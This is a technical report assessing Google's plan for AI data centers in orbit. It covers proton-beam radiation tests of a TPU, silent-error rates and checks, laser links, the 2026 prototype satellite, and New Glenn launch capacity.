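Radiation harms a chip in two ways. A single fast particle can leave a trail of electric charge that flips a stored bit or disturbs a calculation. The chip may be undamaged but hold a wrong number, as movetheneedle.news' *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) explains. Over months and years, charge also builds up in the chip's insulating layers and changes how its transistors switch. Engineers measure this slow damage by the total dose, in rads.

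Radiation-hardened chips are the traditional solution, and Starlink satellites carry some. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations old. Google therefore needs to know how well an ordinary TPU tolerates radiation.

### The proton-beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, and its AMD host server. The cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, supplied protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV). The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it.

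The chip needed its main heatsink to run at full power, but that heatsink would have blocked the proton beam, so the team aimed the beam from below. The protons passed through the chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board before reaching the silicon. These layers slowed the protons by varying amounts and produced some secondary particles. Radiation-sensitive film confirmed that most of the protons got through.

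The team ran three kinds of software. The first tested memory by writing patterns and reading them back, and it logged any errors and kept running. The second worked the arithmetic units hard and used little memory. The third ran a complete transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. The arithmetic tests and the transformer stopped at the first significant error, so the team could measure the dose needed to cause one.

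The preprint's expected dose behind 10 mm of aluminum (150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five) comes from standard software for modeling radiation in space. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* incorrectly describes it as something Google observed in the beam. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so even at the lowest rate it took only 75 minutes to deliver the dose expected from a year in orbit.

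### Total dose

Damage from accumulated radiation looks like a smaller problem than errors caused by single particles. The memory tests began to show irregularities at 2 krad, 2.7 times the expected five-year dose. Everything else, including the transformer, still worked at 15 krad, which was 20 times the five-year dose and the highest the team tried. The team tested a single chip to that level and attributed no permanent failure to dose. Based on these results, Google Research called Trillium "surprisingly radiation-hard", but its post left out the less favorable error rates from single particles.

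The size of the margin depends on Google's estimate of 150 rad a year, and other engineers use much higher numbers. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) gives 10 to 100 krad as the requirement for electronics that must last several years in space. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* equates Google's 15 krad with about 15 years in orbit, or 1,000 rad a year, while at Google's estimate that dose would take 100 years to accumulate.

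These numbers may all be right for different spacecraft. The dose depends strongly on altitude, inclination, shielding and the solar cycle, according to *Orbital Data Centers*, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* advises against using any universal figure. The difference would matter to Google, because at 1,000 rad a year the memory would reach 2 krad after two years, although the processor would still have a threefold margin after five. Google can lower the dose with shielding, but each 10 mm of aluminum adds 27 kg per square meter.

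### Errors from single particles

The transformer produced wrong results without any hardware warning, an error called silent data corruption, about once per 17 rad. The rate ranged from one per 14.4 rad to one per 20 rad depending on the workload. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the processor's logic and on-chip memory. In the large memory stacks, the built-in error-correcting code detected errors it could not repair about once per 44 rad, averaged over 203 events. The TPU itself crashed once per 5,000 rad. The host server crashed more often, at one crash per 450 rad for its processor and one per 400 rad for its memory.

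By the preprint's conversion, 17 rad corresponds to about 134 million protons per square centimeter, so if the processor has an area of about 7 square centimeters, only one proton in a billion causes a silent error. But a chip running the transformer up to 15 krad would have made nearly 900 of these errors. "No permanent failure" means that the chip still worked afterwards, even if it had made errors during the test.

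The next table scales the results to the illustrative rack of 64 chips, assuming 150 rad a year and one host server for every four chips. The doses per event come from the preprint.

| Event | Dose per event | Per year, one chip or host | Per year, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 | 560 |
| Uncorrectable error in TPU memory | 44 rad | 3.4 | 220 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2 |
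| Crash from host processor | 450 rad | 0.33 | 5 |
| Crash from host memory | 400 rad | 0.38 | 6 |

A rack would therefore make one silent error every 15 to 16 hours. About every 38 hours, it would also stop because of an error that the hardware detects, nearly always one caused by the TPUs' memory.

For comparison, Meta reported six incidents of silent corruption in a 54-day training run of its Llama 3 model (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). The run used up to 16,000 chips, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The rate per chip in orbit would be more than 3,000 times higher. The true gap is probably smaller, because Meta counted only the incidents it noticed.

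The errors would also cluster, because the satellite crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly on several orbits a day. A solar storm could raise the error rate near the poles for a day or more. The anomaly crossings are predictable, so an operator could save the state of a job before each one.

### Can a satellite live with wrong answers?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider their rate of about one silent error per chip every 41 days "likely acceptable" for inference, the use of a trained model to answer questions. At that rate, a chip answering one question per second would give roughly one wrong answer in 3 million because of these errors, far below the rate at which language models make mistakes for other reasons.

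This calculation assumes that each particle spoils only one answer, and a test of another AI chip casts some doubt on that. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a small accelerator that classified pictures under a proton beam of 20 to 58 MeV. In one incident it gave the same kind of wrong answer 39 times in a row, naming a category that none of its ten test pictures belonged to. It kept running at its normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. All nine failures in the test began while a wide beam covered the memory and other parts of the board, and none began while a narrower beam was centered on the processor. A particle probably changed something the accelerator kept using, such as a stored setting or part of the model.

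If every silent error in a rack persisted like that, and the operator took half an hour on average to notice, the satellite would produce suspect answers for about 3% of its working time. That is a worst case, since many hits disturb only one calculation and have no lasting effect. The satellite could cut the suspect share to about 0.05% by testing its model every minute with a question whose answer is known, and reloading the model if the answer changed. This test would miss faults that don't affect that question, so the satellite should also vary the questions and reload the model regularly, even when the answers are correct. With these precautions, inference on a single rack looks manageable.

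### Why training is harder

An undetected error during training can stay in the model, and satellites that average their corrections would all receive it. The preprint does not establish how much harm this would do or how well software could prevent it.

Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models, with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on an Nvidia chip and flipped bits in its matrix multiplications to see how much harm this did. Each number had 16 bits, of which one gives the sign, eight the exponent (the number's scale) and seven the digits. In the first experiment, only flips in the exponent did measurable damage. Flips at two exponent positions made the model worse, and flips at three others produced "not a number", an invalid value that spreads through later calculations. This is expected, because flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a small number by about 3 ×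 10³⁸, while flipping the last digit changes it by less than 1%.

Errors in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, did little lasting harm. Errors in the backward pass, when the software works out how to correct the model, could raise the overall size of the correction from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Less visible errors still left the parameters different from those of a clean run, often without affecting the model's quality. The team injected faults in one step out of every ten, much more often than radiation would, so an isolated hit in orbit should do less damage than the worst cases in these tests.

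Google already deals with silent errors on Earth, where the usual cause is a defective chip. While training its Gemini 2.5 models, it immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the faulty one, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one confirmed error per 6,700 steps.

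If a training step takes a second, a single rack in orbit would have one silent error in about 56,000 steps. The full 81-satellite cluster, with 5,184 chips, would have one in about 690 steps, or one every 11 or 12 minutes. Repeating ten times as many steps as Google did for Gemini 2.5 would use only 2.5% of the computing time.

In one respect the method suits space better than the ground, because a healthy chip that a proton has hit will normally get the right answer when it repeats a step, while a defective chip may make the same mistake again. Google would have to change how it responds to errors, though. On Earth it removes the chip that made the error from the job, which in orbit would gradually discard good chips. The tests that Google runs on idle machines, which *Gemini* (2023) describes, would not help much either, because a passing particle usually leaves no defect to find.

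Errors that the hardware reports would interrupt the 81-satellite cluster about every 28 minutes. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google handled hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run across multiple groups of 8,960 chips, losing tens of seconds each time. The software continued with fewer chips while the failed group recovered. Satellites linked by laser would need equivalent software.

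### Catching the errors that raise no alarm

Altenbernd and colleagues could detect and undo harmful updates by watching for abnormal measurements and recomputing the latest training step, but this method can miss small errors that look like ordinary training noise. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that error-correcting memory does not help with these errors because it protects stored data, not the arithmetic.

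A checksum on the arithmetic can help. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984. Suppose the chip multiplies two tables of numbers, *W* and *X*, to get *Y*. The software adds up the rows of *W* to make one extra row, *s*. Then, with exact arithmetic,

*s* × *X* = the sum of the rows of *Y*

If the two sides of the check differ, an error has occurred. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes such methods as detecting errors with almost no overhead.

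The check can miss small errors because AI chips round their numbers heavily. The two sides never match exactly, so the software has to tolerate small differences. Two errors of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum. Giving the rows different weights helps, but *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* shows that, for any fixed number of weighted sums, some combination of errors can still go undetected. The check also covers only multiplication and similar operations. Altenbernd and colleagues mention an earlier team that tried checksums on faulty machines with little success, apparently because the faults lay outside the multiplication units.

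The most thorough check is to run every calculation twice on different chips and compare the results. This would catch almost any isolated error but would halve the rack's capacity, which is hard to justify when power and cooling are so expensive to launch. Using checksums on the multiplications and repeating calculations when something looks wrong seems like a better compromise, with full duplication for occasional audits.

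### How far the results carry over to 2029

The biggest gap in the beam test is that it used only protons. Satellites in this orbit are also exposed to galactic cosmic rays, which include heavier nuclei that 10 millimeters of aluminum does not stop. The charge a particle leaves along its path grows with the square of its own charge, so an iron nucleus leaves 676 times as much as a proton at the same speed. Such a hit can flip several bits at once, and in some chips it triggers latch-up, an internal short circuit that can burn out the part unless the power is cut quickly. Protons can produce a weaker version of this through collisions inside the silicon, but a proton test cannot rule out the worst cases. A heavy-ion test would therefore be more useful to Google than another proton test.

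Testing with higher-energy protons would also improve the data. Google's protons started at 67 MeV and lost energy on the way to the chip, and silicon often becomes somewhat more prone to upsets as proton energy rises. NASA's *NVidia GTX 1050 GPU SEE Test Report* describes a 2017 test with 200 MeV protons.

Only one chip reached 15 krad, so the test gives little information about how much chips vary, although a twentyfold margin leaves room for a lot of variation. The published crash rate is less certain because it may be based on only a few crashes. At one crash per 5 krad, that chip would have crashed about three times. The short test also didn't reproduce five years of heat and wear. Some of the charge that radiation leaves in a chip leaks away over time, while other damage develops slowly, so it is unclear whether the short exposure overstates or understates the damage.

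The 2029 satellites may also carry a different chip, since Trillium will be several generations old by then. Ironwood has six times as much memory per chip as Trillium, so at the same error rate per gigabyte, a rack of 64 chips would have about 1,300 uncorrectable memory errors a year instead of 220. Ironwood also has two processor dies instead of one, which could double the silent errors. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a satellite AI chip with built-in redundancy, notes that packing more circuits onto a chip can raise its total error rate even when each bit becomes less vulnerable, and that smaller transistors make multiple-bit errors more common. However, newer chips do more work per error, so the error rate per answer may not get worse.

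No comparable error rates for Ironwood or its successors appear to be public. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, mentions a proton-beam test of TPUs running AI workloads, but this may be the 2025 test. Memory needs particular attention in any new test. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* proposes using counts of corrected memory errors to decide when to save or move a job, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could not get reliable counts because the memory's firmware reports single-bit corrections only above a threshold set by the manufacturer. Google may have to ask its memory suppliers for different firmware to get them.

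Ordinary parts can be weak points too, as the host server's crashes suggest. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes how engineers put seven commercial solid-state drives in a 202 MeV proton beam. Western Digital's drives had a tenth as many interruptions as two rival brands, and the beam destroyed one of the rivals' drives. The engineers expect one of the better models to be interrupted about once every two years at 500 km. Testing several brands of each part and picking the best is much cheaper than hardening the parts against radiation.

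Rojas reports that Google shook the whole prototype along three axes to imitate a launch, and that individual components can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity. The 2029 hardware will also have to pass its own launch test, because a satellite with 16 times as many chips, large folded panels and a different rocket will vibrate differently.

### The laser link on a bench

Google's laser test was much simpler. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used off-the-shelf components to send 800 Gbps each way across a short open path. According to Google Research, the test used a single pair of transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. The preprint does not give the path's length.

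The test link ran at eight times the rate of Starlink's laser links, and twelve such transceiver pairs would carry the 9.6 Tbps that Google wants from one beam. The test also showed that equipment made for optical fiber can work across a gap. These transceivers already reach such speeds in fiber, so high speed over a short gap was expected. The hard part of the design is keeping the light on target between two moving satellites.

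The receiver has to focus incoming light into a fiber core about 10 micrometers wide. With a 10 cm telescope, a tilt of 10 microradians would move the spot by half its width and lose more than half the light. On a bench, an engineer can align the two ends once and clamp them down, but in the 81-satellite formation the direction to a neighbor changes by up to about 1,000 microradians every second. Knowing the satellites' positions would not be enough to aim, because an error of 5 cm at 100 meters is 500 microradians. The terminals would have to find each other's light and then follow it continuously.

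Vibration makes the laser harder to aim. A telescope 10 cm long tilts by one microradian if one end moves by a tenth of a micrometer, and the satellite's spinning wheels, and perhaps coolant pumps, could move it. If the link drops out for a hundredth of a second at 800 Gbps, a gigabyte of data has to be sent again. Heat can also bend the mounting. If one of two aluminum struts, each 10 cm long and 10 cm apart, becomes 1 °C warmer than the other, the telescope tilts by 23 microradians. Existing laser terminals handle such problems with fast steering mirrors, so Google can probably solve them, but its bench test did not include vibration or uneven heating.

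A vacuum would help the laser link by removing air turbulence, but it would also remove the airflow that cools data-center transceivers, and glues and plastics can release vapors that settle on lenses. The effect of radiation is also unknown. It can displace atoms inside lasers and light detectors and make them less efficient. Google's proton test covered the TPU and its host, but the preprint reports no such test of the optical parts. In October 2026, the research center imec and Indiana University announced a program to test how radiation affects advanced electronic and photonic components, movetheneedle.news reported, but their work is only beginning.

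Doppler shift, a difficulty for ordinary satellite links, should almost disappear in Google's cluster. Satellites on different orbits can pass each other at several kilometers per second, which shifts the frequency of the light by several gigahertz. Neighbors in the cluster would move at 0.2 meters per second or less relative to each other, and the resulting shift of about 0.1 megahertz would hardly affect the receivers.

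Google could test pointing and vibration on the ground with a shaker and a vacuum chamber, but testing the link over long distances is harder. Over a kilometer or more of open air, turbulence bends and distorts a beam in ways that would not occur in orbit, so a poor result would be hard to interpret. The link test planned for 2027 should therefore be much more informative than the bench result, especially if the two satellites hold a link for hours while the distance and direction between them change.

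## What the 2026 prototype in orbit has shown

The prototype launched on 1 October 2026 is Google's first chance to see how a TPU performs after launch and under vacuum, heat and radiation together. Proton beam tests cover only radiation, and shaker tests cover only vibration. By early December Google had shown that the satellite works, but it did not appear to have published measurements of its performance. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

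### The satellite

The prototype, which Google built with Planet, flew on SpaceX's Transporter-18, a rideshare mission on which many customers shared one Falcon 9 rocket, as Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). The flight carried more than 100 other spacecraft, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). The climb from Vandenberg in California takes about ten minutes, and Rojas puts the sustained load on the spacecraft at up to 10 times the force of gravity. Single components can undergo 100 times the force of gravity, which makes a one-kilogram heatsink pull on its mounting as hard as a 100 kg weight does on the ground.

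The solar panels produce up to about 1 kW, which 新智元 compares to a household electric heater. Under the preprint's assumptions, generating that much power takes about 4 square meters of panel. The satellite has four TPUs but can switch on only one at a time.

The press accounts do not name the TPU generation. Trillium seems most likely, because Google had already tested it in a proton beam. An Ironwood chip and its share of the server would draw about 1.6 kW at full load, more than the panels supply, although Google could run one below full power. According to *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편* (2026), from the Korean outlet iNews24, the satellites planned for 2027 will carry higher-performance TPUs, which also suggests that the prototype carries an older chip.

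The prototype is in a sun-synchronous orbit, and its panels will almost never be in the shade, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The panels may be shaded more often than that, because Transporter flights have usually gone to orbits that cross the equator nearer the middle of the day than dawn or dusk, and SpaceX flew a separate rideshare to dawn-dusk orbit in January 2026. If Transporter-18 followed the usual pattern, the prototype spends about 35 minutes of every orbit in the Earth's shadow. Public tracking data should settle the question. Good temperature results would be more reassuring for 2029 if the prototype does pass through shadow, because warming and cooling 15 times a day strains a satellite more than steady sunlight does.

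### Why a chip runs for only 20 minutes

Before the first tests in orbit, NPR reported that the chips would run for 15 minutes at a time because of heat. After the tests, 新智元 reported about 20 minutes, also because of heat. The difference could be rounding, or the satellite may stay slightly cooler than Google expected. *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, instead attributes the short runs to limited solar power and describes the satellite as sleeping between runs to recharge.

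Heat is the more convincing explanation. A battery of about 6 kg could supply the third of a kilowatt-hour needed to run 1 kW of equipment for 20 minutes. But the largest side of a refrigerator-sized satellite, perhaps 1.2 square meters, would shed only about half a kilowatt at 45 °C, after allowing for infrared from the Earth. The remaining half-kilowatt would warm 25 kg of aluminum around the chip by 27 °C in 20 minutes, and the equipment would then have to stay off until the metal cooled.

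Storing heat this way makes sense for a cheap prototype, but not for a full rack. Absorbing half the heat a 100 kW rack produces in 20 minutes, with the same temperature rise, would take 2.5 tons of aluminum. The 2029 satellites will have to shed heat as fast as their chips produce it. The prototype's short runs test how well heat moves from the chip to the radiator, but not whether a satellite can keep that balance for months.

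Google could still learn about steady operation by running a chip more slowly and finding the power at which its temperature stops rising. That power would probably be the satellite's most useful measurement for designing a larger satellite's radiators. Project director Travis Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on the current mission. If Google published their mass and area, outsiders could check the 3 to 8 kg per square meter assumed above for a rack-scale satellite.

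### What the haiku proves

Engineers spent about three weeks switching on and checking the subsystems. In the last week of October they sent the first prompt, asking Gemma 4, an open model Google had loaded before launch, for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU in orbit. The answer came down as the satellite passed over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core." The engineers then asked for limericks and a technical status report on the payload. 新智元 reported that everything was normal.

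The original source is Google's statement of 30 October, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026), which reports "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". The claim is limited to TPUs, since an Nvidia chip had already run a Gemma model in orbit.

For the haiku to arrive, the server had to start up after the launch, load the model from storage and pass the prompt to a TPU. The TPU had to complete billions of calculations without overheating, and the radio had to carry the text both ways. So the hardware involved survived the ascent well enough to do its job, which Google could not be sure of from vibration tests on the ground. But the haiku needed only one TPU, so it is not evidence that all four survived.

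The run also provides almost no evidence about radiation. At the error rate from the beam test, a 20-minute run has about one chance in 3,000 of a silent error. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, 29 out of 30 runs would have none. A poem is a poor test for errors because it has no right answer, so a small arithmetic mistake might replace one plausible word with another without anyone noticing. A better test would run a fixed prompt with all randomness switched off and compare the output, number by number, with that of the same run on the ground.

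### What a year of running could measure

The mission is meant to show how well Google's chips withstand the strain of launch and then the radiation, heat and cold in orbit, according to NPR's report on a Google post published before launch, Beals's *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (2026). At the end of October, the thermal and radiation checks were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *Google’s Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026). Since then, Google does not appear to have published error counts, chip temperatures, sustained power or the number of runs. The satellite was only two months into its planned year, too early for a result on lifetime.

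Even a full year may not produce very good statistics on radiation. If one TPU runs for 20 minutes on every orbit, or about five hours a day, Google could expect about two silent errors in the year at the beam-test rate. If it counted exactly two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the measured rate to almost four times as high.

Google can estimate the error rate more precisely by choosing when to run. Most of the protons that reach a satellite in this kind of orbit hit it in the South Atlantic Anomaly, which typically takes 10 to 20 minutes to cross. If engineers saved the runs for those crossings, they might catch eight or nine errors in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two. A schedule built around convenient passes over Svalbard would miss most of the protons.

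The flight could more easily settle the disagreement about dose. If the true dose is 1,000 rad a year instead of the 150 that Google calculated, even one ordinary run per orbit should produce about 12 silent errors instead of two. But a year's dose of 150 rad is far below the 2,000 rad at which the chip's memory began to behave irregularly in the beam, so the prototype will probably not test Google's safety margin for accumulated damage.

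Four chips are also too few to give a useful failure rate. Even if all four last the year, the annual failure rate could still be as high as about 50%, at 95% confidence. The number of spares a rack needs depends on whether closer to 1% or 5% of its chips fail each year, and the prototype cannot distinguish the two. Google will have to rely on its data centers for that estimate and use the satellite to look for unexpected kinds of failure. Those matter more in orbit, where failures are harder to fix. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that upkeep problems there become 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex.

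### Starcloud and other AI chips in orbit

Starcloud, an Nvidia-backed startup, launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centers. OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* describes the chip as 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor previously in space. About a month after launch, the satellite was answering questions with the language model Gemma. Parameter reported that the company also used nanoGPT, a small program for building language models, to train a model on the works of Shakespeare.

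Training the "first AI model trained in space" was a smaller step than the phrase suggests. With standard settings, the nanoGPT Shakespeare exercise trains a model of about 10 million parameters and takes around three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor. If the H100 made silent errors as often as Google's TPU did in the beam, the chance of one during a three-minute run would be about 1 in 20,000. The run showed that training software works in orbit, but not whether a job lasting weeks would survive.

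An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so Starcloud faced much the same cooling problem as Google. Starcloud does not appear to have published how many hours the chip ran, how hot it became or how many faults it had. The two satellites are therefore hard to compare on anything but their first tasks, which Starcloud's ran about eleven months earlier. The Chinese BUPT-1 satellite is less powerful, but it is more useful to other engineers because Li and colleagues published an analysis of its telemetry.

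NAVI-Orbital, a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran the language model Gemma 3 on Loft Orbital's YAM-9 satellite to analyze pictures from the satellite's own sensor, according to AInauten's *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit*. Sending down a description instead of a picture saves bandwidth, so this kind of computing can be worthwhile on a single small satellite. Google's business, by contrast, depends on running large amounts of general computing more cheaply in orbit than on the ground.

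Parameter reported that Starcloud planned to launch a second satellite in October 2026, carrying several H100s and Nvidia's newer Blackwell hardware. If Starcloud releases measurements from several chips working at once, they would come closer to showing how a rack performs in orbit than Google's prototype does.

### Two more satellites in 2027

Google originally planned for Planet to test the chips and the laser link together on one two-satellite mission. Instead, the October satellite went up alone, several months early, and two new ones are due to follow in 2027 to test the link between them. De Selding reported that Planet's contract covered two satellites, and it is unclear whether Planet will build all three.

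Splitting the mission looks like a good decision. Google gets results on the chips without waiting for the laser equipment and can correct any problems in the next pair of satellites. The link test also no longer depends on the first satellite, which may have stopped working by then. The drawback is that the 2027 launch is less certain than a flight already under contract. EconoTimes calls it a "potential" mission, and 杨 describes it as conditional on the prototype doing well.

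The companies have not announced the link's speed or the distance between the satellites, and the value of the test depends on both. A 100 Gbps link over hundreds of kilometers would only repeat what Starlink already does. An 800 Gbps link over a kilometer or less, using the kind of data-center transceivers that Google bench-tested, would be the first real trial of the 2025 design. Keeping the satellites at that distance for weeks would be at least as impressive as the data rate.

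Results from all three satellites could influence the 2029 flight, but less as the launch approaches. The dates below assume that Google finalizes most of the hardware design about 18 months before launch, in the second half of 2027, and can keep changing software after that.

| Result | Likely date | What it could still change for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures of the chip and radiator | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Radiator size, chip speed, the joints between chip and radiator |
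| Silent errors and crashes | Mid-2027, after enough runs | Shielding, choice of memory, checking software |
| Failures over a full year | October 2027 | Mostly software and operating plans |
| Laser pointing and data rate | A few months after the 2027 launch | Laser terminals if the pair flies early in the year, otherwise software |
| Holding formation | A few months after the 2027 launch | Control software, even after the 2029 launch |

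If the pair launches late in 2027, Google will have to order laser terminals for the larger satellites before it knows how well the first ones work. It could wait for those results and launch the larger satellites later. Google has little commercial reason to hurry, since Beals told NPR that he does not expect computing in orbit to be cheaper within five years.

### From four chips to a rack

A rack has sixteen times as many chips as the prototype, but the overall step up in scale is larger than that. The table compares the prototype with the illustrative 100 kW satellite used in earlier sections.

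| | 2026 prototype | Rack-scale satellite |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs on board | 4 | 64 |
| TPUs running at once | 1 | 64 |
| Running time | 15 to 20 minutes | Continuous, except perhaps in shadow |
| Power from new solar panels | Up to 1 kW | 127 kW |
| Area of solar panels | About 4 m² | About 470 m² |

If the prototype runs one chip for 20 minutes per orbit, the larger satellite would run about 300 times as many chip-hours a day.

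Google's findings about a single chip or tray should carry over best to the rack-scale satellites. These include how to mount a TPU so that it survives launch, how often radiation disturbs it, how to restart a server by radio, and how to catch a wrong result. The radiation findings will carry over less well if Google changes to a newer chip. Google describes pipes that wick heat to radiators, which suggests that the prototype has heat pipes. If it does, their behavior in orbit is another useful result. On the ground, gravity can help or hinder the liquid returning through the wick, depending on the pipe's angle. NPR reported that the satellite went through a thermal vacuum chamber before launch, so Google can compare the same hardware with and without gravity.

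The prototype runs only one TPU, so it can't test how chips work together. It doesn't use the fast connections that join a rack's 64 chips into one computer. It also can't reproduce the sudden swings in power when all the chips start and stop computing at once, or show whether the others can keep working after one fails.

The electrical system will also have to change. Small satellites commonly distribute power at 28 volts, so 1 kW requires 36 amps. A 100 kW rack would need 3,600 amps, far too much for practical cables, so a large satellite has to use a voltage in the hundreds. But in low Earth orbit, the thin charged gas around a satellite can cause sparks on solar panels above roughly 200 volts. The International Space Station runs its panels at about 160 volts, and at that voltage the rack would still need more than 600 amps.

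Larger satellites also pose mechanical problems. Their radiators have to unfold, whereas a refrigerator-sized satellite can shed much of its heat from its own sides. A panel wing 39 meters long also has to unfold without jamming, and it can then sway slowly for minutes whenever the satellite turns. The wheels that steer the satellite must avoid setting off that motion, and the laser terminals must correct for whatever remains. A link between two small satellites in 2027 will not show whether Google can manage this swaying on large ones.

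Other companies already fly large solar arrays, and Google can buy wings from a supplier whose earlier models have worked. It can also test unfolding on the ground, with cables or air bearings supporting the wing's weight. The largest vacuum chamber for such tests, at a NASA site in Ohio, is about 30 meters across and 37 meters high, slightly too small for a 39-meter wing. Google would have to test such a wing in sections or fly one before 2029.

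## New Glenn's capacity, flight record and price

New Glenn is 98 meters tall and has two stages. The first stage, or booster, has seven engines that burn liquefied natural gas, and it lands on a ship so it can fly again. The second stage burns hydrogen, and Blue Origin discards it after each flight. Estimates below without a named source are this report's calculations.

### Forty-five tons, but to an easier orbit

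The satellites ride inside the fairing, a shell 7 meters wide and 21.9 meters tall with at least 450 cubic meters of usable space, according to Blue Origin's *New Glenn Payload User's Guide* (2018). NASA (2023) described this space as twice the payload volume of any existing rocket. The quoted capacity of 45 tons is for a circular orbit at 200 km, inclined 51.6° to the equator, and includes the mass of the adapter or dispenser that holds the satellites. The guide gives no figure for a sun-synchronous orbit, and Blue Origin does not appear to have published one since.

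We can estimate it from the extra speed the orbit requires. The ground at the equator moves east at 465 meters per second, and a rocket that launches directly into an orbit with inclination *i* gains 465 × cos *i* from that motion. At 51.6° it gains 289 meters per second. At 98°, the inclination of the 650 km sun-synchronous orbit, it loses 65 meters per second. The difference is about 354 meters per second. Climbing from 200 to 650 km takes another 253 meters per second, for a total of about 0.61 km per second.

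The rocket equation converts that speed into payload. If the second stage supplies the extra speed, the mass that reaches orbit falls by a factor of *e* raised to the power of the extra speed divided by the exhaust speed, which is 4.36 km per second for this stage. That mass includes the empty stage, whose weight the guide does not give. But the guide also lists a capacity of 13.6 tons to geostationary transfer orbit, which takes about 2.34 km per second more than the 45-ton orbit. The two capacities are consistent if the empty stage and its leftover propellant weigh *s* tons, where

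(45 + *s*) / (13.6 + *s*) = *e*^(2.34/4.36) = 1.71

This gives *s* ≈ 31 tons. The payload to sun-synchronous orbit is 76 / *e*^(0.61/4.36) − 31, or about 35 tons. Bringing the empty stage down from the higher altitude reduces the payload by about a ton, to 34 tons.

Today's rocket may carry much less. Blue Origin warned in the guide that it would reserve some performance on early flights. Amazon's first New Glenn launch is due to carry 48 internet satellites weighing about 27 tons in total, and Amazon expects larger loads as the rocket improves. If 27 tons is the current limit for that kind of orbit, the sun-synchronous limit is about 20 tons.

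### California or Florida

A rocket normally reaches a sun-synchronous orbit by flying almost due south or north. From Vandenberg, on the California coast, it can fly south over open ocean. According to the guide, Blue Origin planned a Vandenberg site for such orbits in 2018, and in April 2026 the company and the US Space Force announced plans to build one. Vandenberg is the natural choice, but the pad would have to be ready in less than three years, and the booster would need a landing ship in the Pacific.

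Public launch lists instead place Google's flight at Cape Canaveral, although neither company appears to have confirmed the site. The direct path south from there crosses populated parts of Florida. SpaceX has avoided them since 2020 by flying southeast, then turning right offshore, on a path that later crosses Cuba. New Glenn could do the same if regulators agreed. If the turn required 200 to 500 meters per second of extra velocity change, the capacity would fall from 34 tons to between 27 and 31.

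The launch can happen only when the Earth's rotation brings the pad under the intended orbit. Each minute of delay shifts the orbital plane by a quarter of a degree, so a ten-minute delay would hardly affect the sunlight, but an hour's delay would noticeably lengthen the eclipse season. The guide specifies an inclination within 0.12° of the target for ordinary low orbits. If that also holds for this one, correcting the largest expected error would take about 16 meters per second, or a few kilograms of propellant for a 4-ton satellite with ion thrusters.

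### Between two and eleven satellites

The illustrative 100 kW satellite weighs about 4 tons, within a range of 2.6 to 7.8 tons. In the table, a tenth of the payload is reserved for the dispenser.

| Capacity to sun-synchronous orbit | Light satellite, 2.6 tons | Middle estimate, 4 tons | Heavy satellite, 7.8 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 tons (full performance, from California) | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 29 tons (full performance, from Florida) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
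| 20 tons (early performance) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each satellite's folded volume is harder to estimate. Flexible solar panels pack at very roughly 40 kW per cubic meter and rigid ones at 10, so panels for 127 kW would fill 3 to 13 cubic meters. The radiator would add 8 to 15 cubic meters if each folded layer is 5 to 10 cm thick. The chips would take 2 or 3 cubic meters and the rest of the spacecraft 5 to 10, for a total of about 18 to 41 cubic meters per satellite. If gaps, the dispenser and the fairing's tapered nose take up half of the usable space, the remaining 225 cubic meters would hold between 5 and 12 satellites.

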